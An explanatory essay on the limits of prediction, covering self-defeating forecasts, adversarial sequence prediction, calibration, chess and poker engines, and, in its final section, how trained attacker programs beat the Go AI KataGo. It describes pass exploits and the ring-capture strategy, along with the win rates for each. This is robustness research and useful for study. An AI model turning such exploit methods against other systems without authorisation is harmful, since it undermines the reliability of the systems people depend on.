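Philosophers now call the puzzle the paradox of predictability. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers discussed it under that name in Erkenntnis in 2010. According to Ismael, they argued that even in a deterministic world, people can fulfil or defy a prediction of their behaviour once it is revealed to them. The lamp makes this plausible, since it is deterministic and does the opposite of every announced prediction.

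### Announcements that come true

Some reactions to a forecast make it true. If the electrician rewires the lamp to do whatever the switch indicates, any announcement will be correct, so the predictor can choose the one it prefers.

Election forecasts fall between these extremes. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every two points by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, one point's worth of voters move to the underdog. If the pollster publishes f%, the candidate gets

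60 − (f − 50)/2

per cent. This equals f when f is about 56.7, so a forecast of 56.7% comes true.

Scriven replied that voters may change their minds suddenly when the forecast passes 50%. Suppose a candidate has 60% support but would lose 15 points as soon as a poll showed him winning. If the pollster forecasts a win, the candidate gets 45% and loses. If the pollster forecasts a defeat, the candidate gets 60% and wins. As with the lamp, no forecast is correct. If the candidate would lose only five points, the pollster could correctly forecast 55%.

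### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A predictor that faces the same opponent many times might learn from its mistakes. In his 2006 technical report *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg studied programs that are given the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The programs have unlimited time and memory, and Legg counts a sequence as learned if the program makes no mistakes after some point.

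For every such predictor, another program can produce a sequence that it never gets right. The second program asks the predictor for its first guess and outputs the opposite digit. It then shows the predictor that digit, asks for the next guess and outputs the opposite again. If p is the predictor's guess after seeing the first n digits, the rule is

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ).

A simple predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The device outputs the opposite digit, so the sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1 and gets 0, guesses 0 and gets 1, and so on. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…, and the predictor is wrong every time.

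That sequence is not intrinsically hard to predict, and no sequence in the proof defeats every predictor. A predictor that guesses 0 first and then always guesses a change makes only one mistake on that sequence. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 1… defeats this second predictor, but the repeating predictor gets it right from the second digit onwards.

Legg points out that even if the predictor uses randomness, the other program can estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely digit, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

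The defeating program needs to contain only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. This limits how simple a powerful predictor can be. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a predictor 1,000 bits long could learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. Its defeating sequence has a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits, so the predictor should be able to learn it, but it gets every digit wrong.

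A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore be at least n bits long, to within a constant that doesn't depend on n. Legg also shows that it needn't be much longer. His predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits and follows one that agrees with the digits so far. It contains a count of the programs that never stop producing digits, which determines how many it waits for. When n is a million, the predictor needs only about 40 bits more than n, plus a constant.

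The theorem is of limited help to a human opponent, because only sequences that take an enormous amount of computing to produce are hard to predict. Legg describes a short program that can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach, once n is large enough. Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares this limit with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, which 2ⁿ exceeds when n is above 400. So, given a large enough computer, the program could in principle learn any sequence that anything in our universe can generate, including a person's choices.

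### The side with more computing power

Hibbard modelled the problem as a game of matching pennies between two programs, a predictor that wins if their choices match and an evader that wins if they differ. Each program has access to the other's earlier choices.

He proved that if the evader's computing time stays within a known limit, some predictor will win every round after some point. After n rounds, this predictor runs all evader programs of up to n bits for as long as the limit allows, finds the first one that fits the game so far, and predicts the move that program makes next.

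The proof also works with the roles exchanged, so an evader with enough computing power can predict the predictor's guesses and do the opposite forever. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race for computing resources.

The proof assumes that the winner can simulate every possible opponent, which takes far more computing power than any real machine has. Hibbard therefore also ran experiments with modest programs that recorded their opponent's habits in tables. After each round, the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. The rules helped produce this result by giving the winner a larger table, so the experiments don't show that a slightly larger program always wins.

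More frequent random choices made the game stable, and neither side could keep everything. The choices came from a pseudorandom generator, which such simple programs couldn't predict.

### A person against a much larger predictor

A person can't use Scriven's copying strategy against a machine that does vastly more calculation than he can. He can still break even on average at matching pennies by secretly flipping a coin to choose each move. If the machine has to announce its guess and then play it, he can win every round by playing the opposite, which requires no calculation.

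He may also be able to infer a forecast from what the machine does, as the driver did from the insurance agent's refusal. But even if he knows every forecast, he can't always make them all wrong. If two machines announce opposite forecasts about a choice between left and right, one will be correct whatever he does. Scriven noted that a person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions.

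The larger machine can also be the one that defies prediction. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a LessWrong post, a toy monkey is in one of two boxes, and you estimate the probability p that it is in the first. Omega, the larger machine, has simulated your thinking in advance and puts the monkey there with probability p/2, or with certainty if p is 0 or you form no estimate. If you settle on 60%, the true probability is 30%, and if you settle on 30%, it is 15%. Every final estimate is wrong, and you know this as soon as you make it.

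One commenter asked why a slightly wrong estimate matters. If you settle on 1%, the true probability is 0.5%, so most bets based on your estimate would cost you very little. Another commenter proposed using a quantum random number to choose the estimate at the last moment, so Omega would know only the odds.

### How a forecaster can stay calibrated

Weather forecasters give probabilities, so a single dry day doesn't disprove a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. One way to judge forecasters is by calibration. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen in the long run.

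Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten days and 20% on another ten. She is perfectly calibrated if it rains on seven of the first ten days and two of the others. If it rains on only four of the days when she said 70%, those forecasts are 30 percentage points too high. Statisticians often square this gap and average it over all the days to get a calibration score, with zero as the best possible. Her score would be

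(10 × 0.3² + 10 × 0²)/20 = 0.045.

A contrarian can ruin this score for any forecaster who follows a deterministic method. The contrarian makes it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It therefore never rains on the days she says 70% and always rains on the days she says 30%. Every forecast is off by at least 50 points, so her score is never better than 0.25, even if she switches to another deterministic method.

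Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability will expect to be well calibrated. David Oakes (1985) replied in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such forecaster can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In his proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it.

A forecaster can solve the problem by randomising if the weather can't depend on her random draw. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may randomise can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration, whatever the weather.

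One simple method shows how this is possible. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. She has said 40% on ten days, and it rained on six of them, two more than her forecasts implied. She has said 50% on ten other days, and it rained on three, two fewer than implied. For her next forecast, she secretly tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

If it rains, a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 to the surplus, while a forecast of 50% removes 0.5 from the shortfall. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40% removes 0.4 from the surplus, while a forecast of 50% adds 0.5 to the shortfall. Either way, her total error grows by only 0.05 on average. If she had simply said 40%, a contrarian could have added 0.6 by making it rain. With forecasts one percentage point apart, the average growth falls to 0.005.

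She can always find a suitable choice. Days with a forecast of 0% can't have less rain than she predicted, and days with a forecast of 100% can't have more. So there must be either a forecast that has been exactly right so far or two neighbouring forecasts, like 40% and 50%, where the lower has had more rain than predicted and the higher has had less. If the surplus and the shortfall differ in size, she uses a weighted coin.

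Like the randomised weighted majority algorithm, the guarantee fails if the opponent knows the result of the random draw. Every forecaster still scores 0.25 or worse against a lamp that receives the announced percentage and lights whenever that percentage is below 50%.

Good calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much. Foster and Hart (2023), in *"Calibeating"*, give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over six days, but only the first tells you which days will be wet. The first has a perfect Brier score (the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened) of 0, while the second scores 0.25. A predictor facing a person who tosses a fair coin can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% every time, but this gives it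 no advantage at matching pennies.

### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

In these examples, one side is trying to defeat a forecast. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001) that prediction can also fail when both players only want to win and choose their best move.

In a version of matching pennies with different prizes, B buys A an ice cream if both players choose heads and a milkshake if both choose tails. If A chooses heads and B chooses tails, A buys B a Coke. If A chooses tails and B chooses heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like the prizes but not how much the other does.

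Suppose the players care only about the current round. If A is nearly sure that B will choose tails, A chooses tails to match. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and chooses heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other knows the approximate odds.

But a perfectly rational player has a reason to randomise only when both moves are worth exactly the same. If B thinks A will choose heads with probability 0.127, this requires

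0.127 × u(buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × u(winning chips) = 0.127 × u(winning a Coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a milkshake),

where u is the value B puts on each result. Tastes can vary continuously, so the chance that B's tastes satisfy this equation exactly is zero. B could have made only a finite number of different predictions by this stage, so the chance that any of them would produce an exact tie is also zero. Both players therefore choose definite moves, and at least one predicts badly.

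Foster and Young prove that this also happens when the players care about later rounds, in a broad class of games whose equilibria require randomising. Whatever method the players use to learn from each other's moves, at least one never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

An outside observer can still learn the long-run frequencies of play, even when the players can't predict each other's next move. In matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past, and plays the best reply, the overall frequencies approach the equilibrium. Similarly, Foster and Vohra proved that if players make calibrated forecasts, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, as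 drivers do with traffic lights.

The proof assumes that players never choose a move even slightly worse than another, and that they learn only by watching each other's moves. It does not apply to a machine that could also discover a person's tastes or examine how he makes decisions. Even under these assumptions, the proof shows only that at least one player must predict badly, and in a contest with a superintelligence that player could be the human.

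## Random moves against chess engines and erratic bets against poker programs

Foster and Young's players do badly because each needs to forecast the other's behaviour to choose well. But a chess program can beat a person repeatedly without forecasting any of their moves, for a reason that goes back to a result the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1913.

In chess, both players see the whole board and move in turn, and the rules end any game that goes on too long without progress. In principle, then, someone could label every position with its result under perfect play. A final position gets +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. All the earlier positions follow by working backwards:

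V(position) = the largest V that White can move to, if it is White's turn,

V(position) = the smallest V that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn.

The label of the opening position is the value of chess. Nobody knows it, though most experts expect it to be 0. A player who always moves to the position with the best label gets at least this value against every opponent. That is a pure strategy, and its guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance, so a chess player has nothing to gain from the randomness that protects a player in rock-paper-scissors.

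The guarantee also holds against irrational opponents, because the labels depend on where the pieces are, not on why a player put them there. A move that turns a drawn position into a lost one loses even if nobody expected it.

### How an engine handles a move it did not expect

Chess has far too many positions for any computer to label, so a chess engine such as Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for years, looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards from those estimates. Suppose White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The numbers give White's advantage in pawns.

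| White's move | After Black's better reply | After Black's worse reply | Average if Black tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Gamble | −5 | +11 | +3 |

The engine, playing White, chooses the move Steady because it leaves White at least one pawn ahead whatever Black replies. If Black unexpectedly makes the worse reply, White is three pawns ahead instead of one. The engine then searches again from the new position and doesn't need an explanation for Black's mistake.

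An engine that took Black's coin toss into account could have played Gamble and averaged +3. This engine doesn't model its opponent's habits, so it averages a pawn less here. But Black still does a pawn worse on average by tossing a coin than by finding the better reply.

Real engines make mistakes because their estimates can be wrong and because they save time by looking less deeply at moves that seem poor. An engine can therefore miss a sound move that looks like a blunder. Someone who moves at random will rarely find such a move, and would then also have to find the right follow-up moves.

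### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak chess player, writes that he couldn't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, if they played. Anyone who could predict those moves could also play them, and so would be at least as good as Kasparov. But Yudkowsky could give every legal move a probability, and those probabilities might be well calibrated.

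He then imagines a computer that draws its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, he would make the same forecast for the computer's move as for Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

Kasparov and the computer differ in when they play unlikely moves. Suppose that in a typical position 20 moves look ugly to Yudkowsky, and he assigns each a probability of 0.5%, or 10% in total. Kasparov plays an ugly-looking move in about one position in ten, but he picks the positions where it works. The computer plays them just as often, but regardless of the position. Over 40 moves, its chance of playing no ugly-looking moves is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Yudkowsky is therefore dismayed when Kasparov surprises him but pleased when the computer does.

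One reader objected that a calibrated forecaster would give zero probability to moves Kasparov would never make, so the computer would never make them either. But Yudkowsky can't tell which bad-looking moves are brilliant. If he gave them all zero probability, Kasparov would soon play one and show that the forecast was wrong.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a chess game to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, knows the city and can plan a route. Similarly, he can't tell Kasparov's play from an ordinary grandmaster's, so he would make the same guesses about either player's next move. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that Kasparov will win when they play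 each other.

A commenter on the essay did not find this strange. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Someone who opens the windows at random times makes the boiler's timing unpredictable, but the room stays near 20°C unless it loses heat faster than the boiler can supply it.

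### How often random moves would beat the best engine

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If your opponent's rating is D points above yours, your expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives you 1/11, or about 9%, and every further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated a program that picks one of its legal moves at random. The program played 1,000 games against each of the four weakest settings of the chess engine Dragon and received a rating of −122, on a scale where the average chess.com user is rated 611.

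The best engine's rating depends on who tests it and how. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3,829 in a milder variant called Chess324. The same testing group rates Stockfish at about 3,650 in ordinary chess at a slow speed. The Stockfish team says that version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points on version 18. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2,823 in November 2026, on a separate scale for people.

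With 3,650 for the engine, the gap is 3,772 points and the random mover's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^9.43) ≈ 1 in 2.7 billion.

At one game a second, it would earn a point about every 85 years.

This number is unreliable. Using Stockfish's Fischer random rating instead gives 1 in 35 billion. The random mover's rating is just as uncertain. A tournament of more than 50 weak and strong algorithms, some of which mixed random moves into Stockfish's play, put it at 477, which gives 1 in 86 million. Each rating list has its own players and its own zero point, so subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on another gives only a rough estimate.

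The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite against C. There are more than nine such steps between the random mover and Stockfish. If the true odds at each step were 20 to 1, the final answer would be wrong by a factor of nearly 700. tpoppins, in *Near-random movers*, quotes another member of the TalkChess forum, who considers all ratings at the bottom of the scale "totally off". Conventional engines at that level are often weak because of a bug and, unlike a random mover, can play a strong game when the bug doesn't show up.

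The formula probably overstates how well random play would do. Suppose that one legal move in ten is good enough to hold the position, and that a random mover must find one 40 times in a row to survive against an engine that makes no serious mistakes. The chance of that is one in 10⁴⁰. Random play also rarely finishes off a won game. By one rough calculation, a random mover with two rooks against a bare king is about 435 times more likely to give away a rook than to deliver checkmate.

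Random moves worked against some language models. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models each play 30 games against a program that chose legal moves at random. The 29 models that didn't reason step by step before answering won only 0.7% of their games, and the random mover checkmated them in 2.8%. Nearly 72% of these games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions for making a move, and most of the rest were draws. One reasoning model, o3 at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games. The random mover's good results came from models that couldn't complete a game, and any player that kept making legal moves would have got them too.

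Those were models from 2025 or earlier. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives chess ratings for 39 language models. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated 1,648 points above the weakest. By the formula, the weakest would score one point against it in about 13,000 games.

### What an extra queen is worth

Extra pieces help a weak player far more than strange moves do. An amateur who put his own rating at about 1,100 tested this against Stockfish 14, then rated about 3,549, by removing some of its pieces before the game. With equal pieces, his chance of winning would be one in 1.3 million according to the Elo formula.

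| What Stockfish started without | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game he tried |
| A rook | Won about 2% of games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| A queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |

When the engine played without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and played another 30 before he won. He won his first game against the engine when it played without its queen.

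His method was the opposite of Nielson's. He avoided risks, protected his pieces and traded them whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, he started with 39 points of material against 30. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, that becomes 27 against 18, so his lead grows from 30% to 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with. Even predicting this plan perfectly would not have given Stockfish a good answer to it.

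The same handicap is worth less to a weaker player. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to someone of roughly international master strength, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon give a piece away. A player who moves at random would waste even an extra queen in the same way.

### An engine that bets on human mistakes

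Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. This assumption works poorly when Stockfish starts a queen down, because every move loses against the best replies and the engine has little basis for choosing one that would confuse a person.

Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built around a neural network, has versions made for these games. According to *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, these versions constantly play to exploit human habits. They avoid swapping pieces, even when that means retreating a knight to a worse square, and aim for unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. People often fail to punish such moves, though an opponent as strong as Leela probably would.

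Here prediction matters. Suppose a sound move leaves Leela eight pawns behind, while a trap leaves it nine behind if the person sees the right reply and only four behind if he makes the natural mistake. If he makes that mistake with probability m, the trap is better when

−9(1 − m) − 4m > −8,

which means when m is more than 0.2. Against someone who falls for it 60% of the time, the trap leaves Leela six pawns behind on average.

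A person who knows this might try to avoid typical moves. But if he rejects the natural move and picks another at random, he will probably make a different mistake, perhaps a worse one, and Leela will exploit that too. Leela loses its extra pawn only if he finds the right reply. To beat an engine that relies on typical errors, he has to make fewer errors. The amateur's dull plan of swapping pieces is a good start, because Leela's odd-looking retreats are a way of preventing those swaps.

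Randomness has one modest use against such an engine. Flipping a coin to choose between two equally good moves doesn't weaken a player's position, and it makes it harder to prepare a trap for that player's favourite opening. But Leela's traps rely on mistakes that people in general make, so it doesn't need to predict any one person's next move.

### Why a poker player has to mix

Poker players hide their cards, but a player who always plays the same cards the same way reveals them.

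Two players put $50 each into a pot. The first draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she sees it. She can bet $100 or show her card. If she bets, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by paying $100 to see the card.

She should always bet a winner. Suppose she also bluffs with a fraction b of her losers. Then she makes b bluffs for every winner she bets. Calling costs him $100 against a winner and earns him $200 against a bluff, so calling and folding are equally good for him when 200b = 100, or b = 1/2. By a similar calculation, he should call half the time. The table gives the average amount she collects per hand, before subtracting her $50.

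| Her strategy | He always calls | He calls half the time | He always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | $100 | $75 | $50 |
| Bluffs with half her losers | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Always bluffs | $50 | $75 | $100 |

The middle row is the equilibrium strategy. She averages $75 however he decides when to call, so erratic calls don't protect him, and she doesn't need to understand them.

Against a man who always calls, she could make $100 a hand instead of $75 if she stopped bluffing. But if he noticed and started to fold, she would make only $50. She would be risking $25 a hand to gain $25, so exploiting him is a good bet only if she can predict him.

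Some errors make money for a player's opponent even if he doesn't predict them. Suppose the first player is the erratic one and forgets to bet half of her winning hands. Against someone who calls half the time, each of those hands brings her $100 instead of $150, so her average drops to $62.50. He gains an average of $12.50 a hand without noticing the mistake. Bluffing too often or too rarely would not have cost her anything against him.

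If the players swap seats after each hand, the value of the game is zero, as it is in ordinary two-player poker. By the minimax theorem, a player with an equilibrium strategy for both seats therefore doesn't lose on average to anyone who can't see her cards or her random draws. (She can still lose any particular match through bad luck, and a casino's fee can turn an even game into a losing one.)

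### Libratus and the unusual bet

Computing such a strategy for real poker is hard. In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards, all players share five more, and in each of four betting rounds players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Even the two-player game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player poker. It learned its basic strategy by playing against itself, without records of human play. After each practice hand, the program calculated how much better each alternative would have done and added this to a running total called regret. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regret. If calling had a total of 20 and raising 60, it would call a quarter of the time and raise three-quarters of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these practice strategies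 approaches equilibrium.

The practice took place in a simplified game with only certain bet sizes, so an unusual bet can do real damage. Claudico, an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon, treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size in its simplified game, and could therefore misjudge how much money was in the pot. Four professionals beat it in 2015 by $732,713 in chips over 80,000 hands. Their method included unusual bets, which they chose because they had studied this weakness. Someone betting at random would sometimes have landed on the same sizes, but would have lost far more through other mistakes.

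Libratus recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand using the exact size of an opponent's bet. Every night, it added some of its opponents' most common bet sizes to its basic strategy. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The four met in the evenings to compare notes on its weaknesses, but all of them lost. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, and its builders put the statistical significance of the result at 99.98%.

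Each hand began with forced bets, called blinds, of $50 and $100, so the margin of $14.72 a hand was about 15% of the larger blind. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of $75 a hand, about five times what the professionals lost. Libratus did not try to model them individually, so it probably won less than a program that exploited their habits would have.

Libratus only approximated equilibrium, so its guarantee was also approximate. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta had come much closer in limit poker, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes. Even the best possible opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program.

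### Six players

The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two collects a dollar from each of them. If they all toss fair coins, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose you keep tossing your coin, but one of your opponents always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails. Whichever side your coin lands on, you match one of them and pay the other a dollar, so you lose every round even though you are still playing your equilibrium strategy.

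The two stubborn players don't need to have planned this. Similarly, a reckless poker player may throw away chips in a way that helps the person on your left and hurts you. His recklessness still costs somebody money, but your strategy no longer guarantees that you won't lose some of it.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em without any such guarantee. When it looked ahead, it allowed for each opponent switching between Pluribus's own basic strategy and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This made it less dependent on a single forecast of how they would play.

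In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. After a correction for the luck of the cards, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. The copies won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. These margins are good by professional standards, but much less certain than Libratus's.

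Later programs needed less game-specific design. Student of Games, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2023, uses one method for chess, Go and two-player no-limit hold'em, and it beat the strongest poker program then openly available. Nobody has solved no-limit hold'em exactly, even for two players. But professionals now study with commercial programs called solvers, which compute near-equilibrium play for any situation the user enters, and the big online poker sites forbid players to consult them during a game. Many players learn the solver's strategy first and then depart from it when an opponent keeps making the same mistake, which is profitable only while the opponent continues to make it.

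## The strange play that beats superhuman Go programs

The closest recorded case to the stories of irrational behaviour defeating a superior predictor comes from Go. In 2022, a program that loses to beginners started to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in nearly every game. This is surprising because a chess engine can beat a random mover without predicting its moves, as it only has to reply well to each one. In Go, too, both players see the whole board and take turns, so strange moves should also fail.

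In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out the moves that could follow. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the network alone plays like a top-100 European player, and that KataGo is stronger than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions a move.

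### A program trained against one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to find KataGo's weaknesses. It started with random settings and learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could give the network any position and get the probability of each reply. When the attacker looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to choose KataGo's.

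The attacker won partly because it could predict KataGo, whereas the weak side in Sheckley's story wins because the strong side can't predict it.

The researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more deeply.

The attacker first learned to exploit how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, an empty region touching stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo playing without search.

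Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost its next 1,000 games, so they trained a new one against the patched version. After about a million games, and 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the new attacker had a much better method.

### The ring

The attacker places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

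| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million positions, one move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker searched only 600 positions a move throughout.

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the attacker's wins in detail. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would have agreed, because the attacker's opening was poor. The attacker began to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often with only one move to go.

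KataGo's input included every stone the attacker had placed, but the program incorrectly evaluated the safety of its own group, so its forecast of who was winning was wrong.

Deeper search helps KataGo, but the benefit grows slowly. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions a move. Each was the last position from which it could still have won. When they let it search a billion positions, it still chose a losing move in all five.

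### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. If it counts them three times, it rates a group with four liberties as safe as one with twelve.

Rings are rare in ordinary games. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer estimated that a simple count of this kind gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so learning a better method would have helped little in training. He was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

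An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports part of it. They broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, chosen because it made almost no difference to the real state of the game, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

A later test suggests that the neighbour-to-neighbour design is not the whole cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go program on a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached top human level with deep search, but an attacker still beat it with rings in 78% of games. The researchers now suspect that training by self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

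### A person who learned the pattern

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same strategy to beat several more of the top programs.

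The attacker is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played over 2,300 games against members of the public on the KGS Go server and earned a novice's rank. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

Such circles can't include a perfect Go player, because Zermelo's reasoning about chess also applies to Go. KataGo only approximates perfect play, and its approximation fails in some positions.

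### Unfamiliar play is not random play

The ring is unfamiliar to KataGo because it leads to positions that hardly ever came up in KataGo's training. But it isn't random, since the attacker follows much the same plan each time, and a person can learn that plan from a video. In matching pennies, by contrast, choosing by a fair coin flip is familiar to everyone but still unpredictable.

Unlike a secret coin, an unfamiliar plan protects a player only until the opponent learns the right reply.

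A random mover would almost never build the ring. Suppose the ring needs stones on 20 particular points out of 250 empty ones, and the random mover has 100 moves. The chance that those moves cover all 20 points is below 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, even if KataGo never captures or blocks anything. The odds improve because a ring could be built in many places, but the random mover would also be losing most of the board to KataGo.

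Wang and colleagues also tested uniformly random moves, which won every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search. Random play no longer won once they stopped this network from passing early, which suggests that the network had been losing won games by ending them too soon. Letting the network search even four positions a move also made it much harder to beat. Random moves failed against the patched version of the strongest network, even with search turned off.

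### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions containing rings. This small amount of practice was enough to counter the known attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against the network alone, and none of 400 when KataGo used search.

The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo. The attacker learned to build the ring in a different part of the board and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

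Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's continued training of KataGo on ring positions, the second was training KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and the third was the transformer. They then trained new attackers against each resulting system. The table gives their figures, plus the 27% win rate reported in *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

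| Version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
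| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
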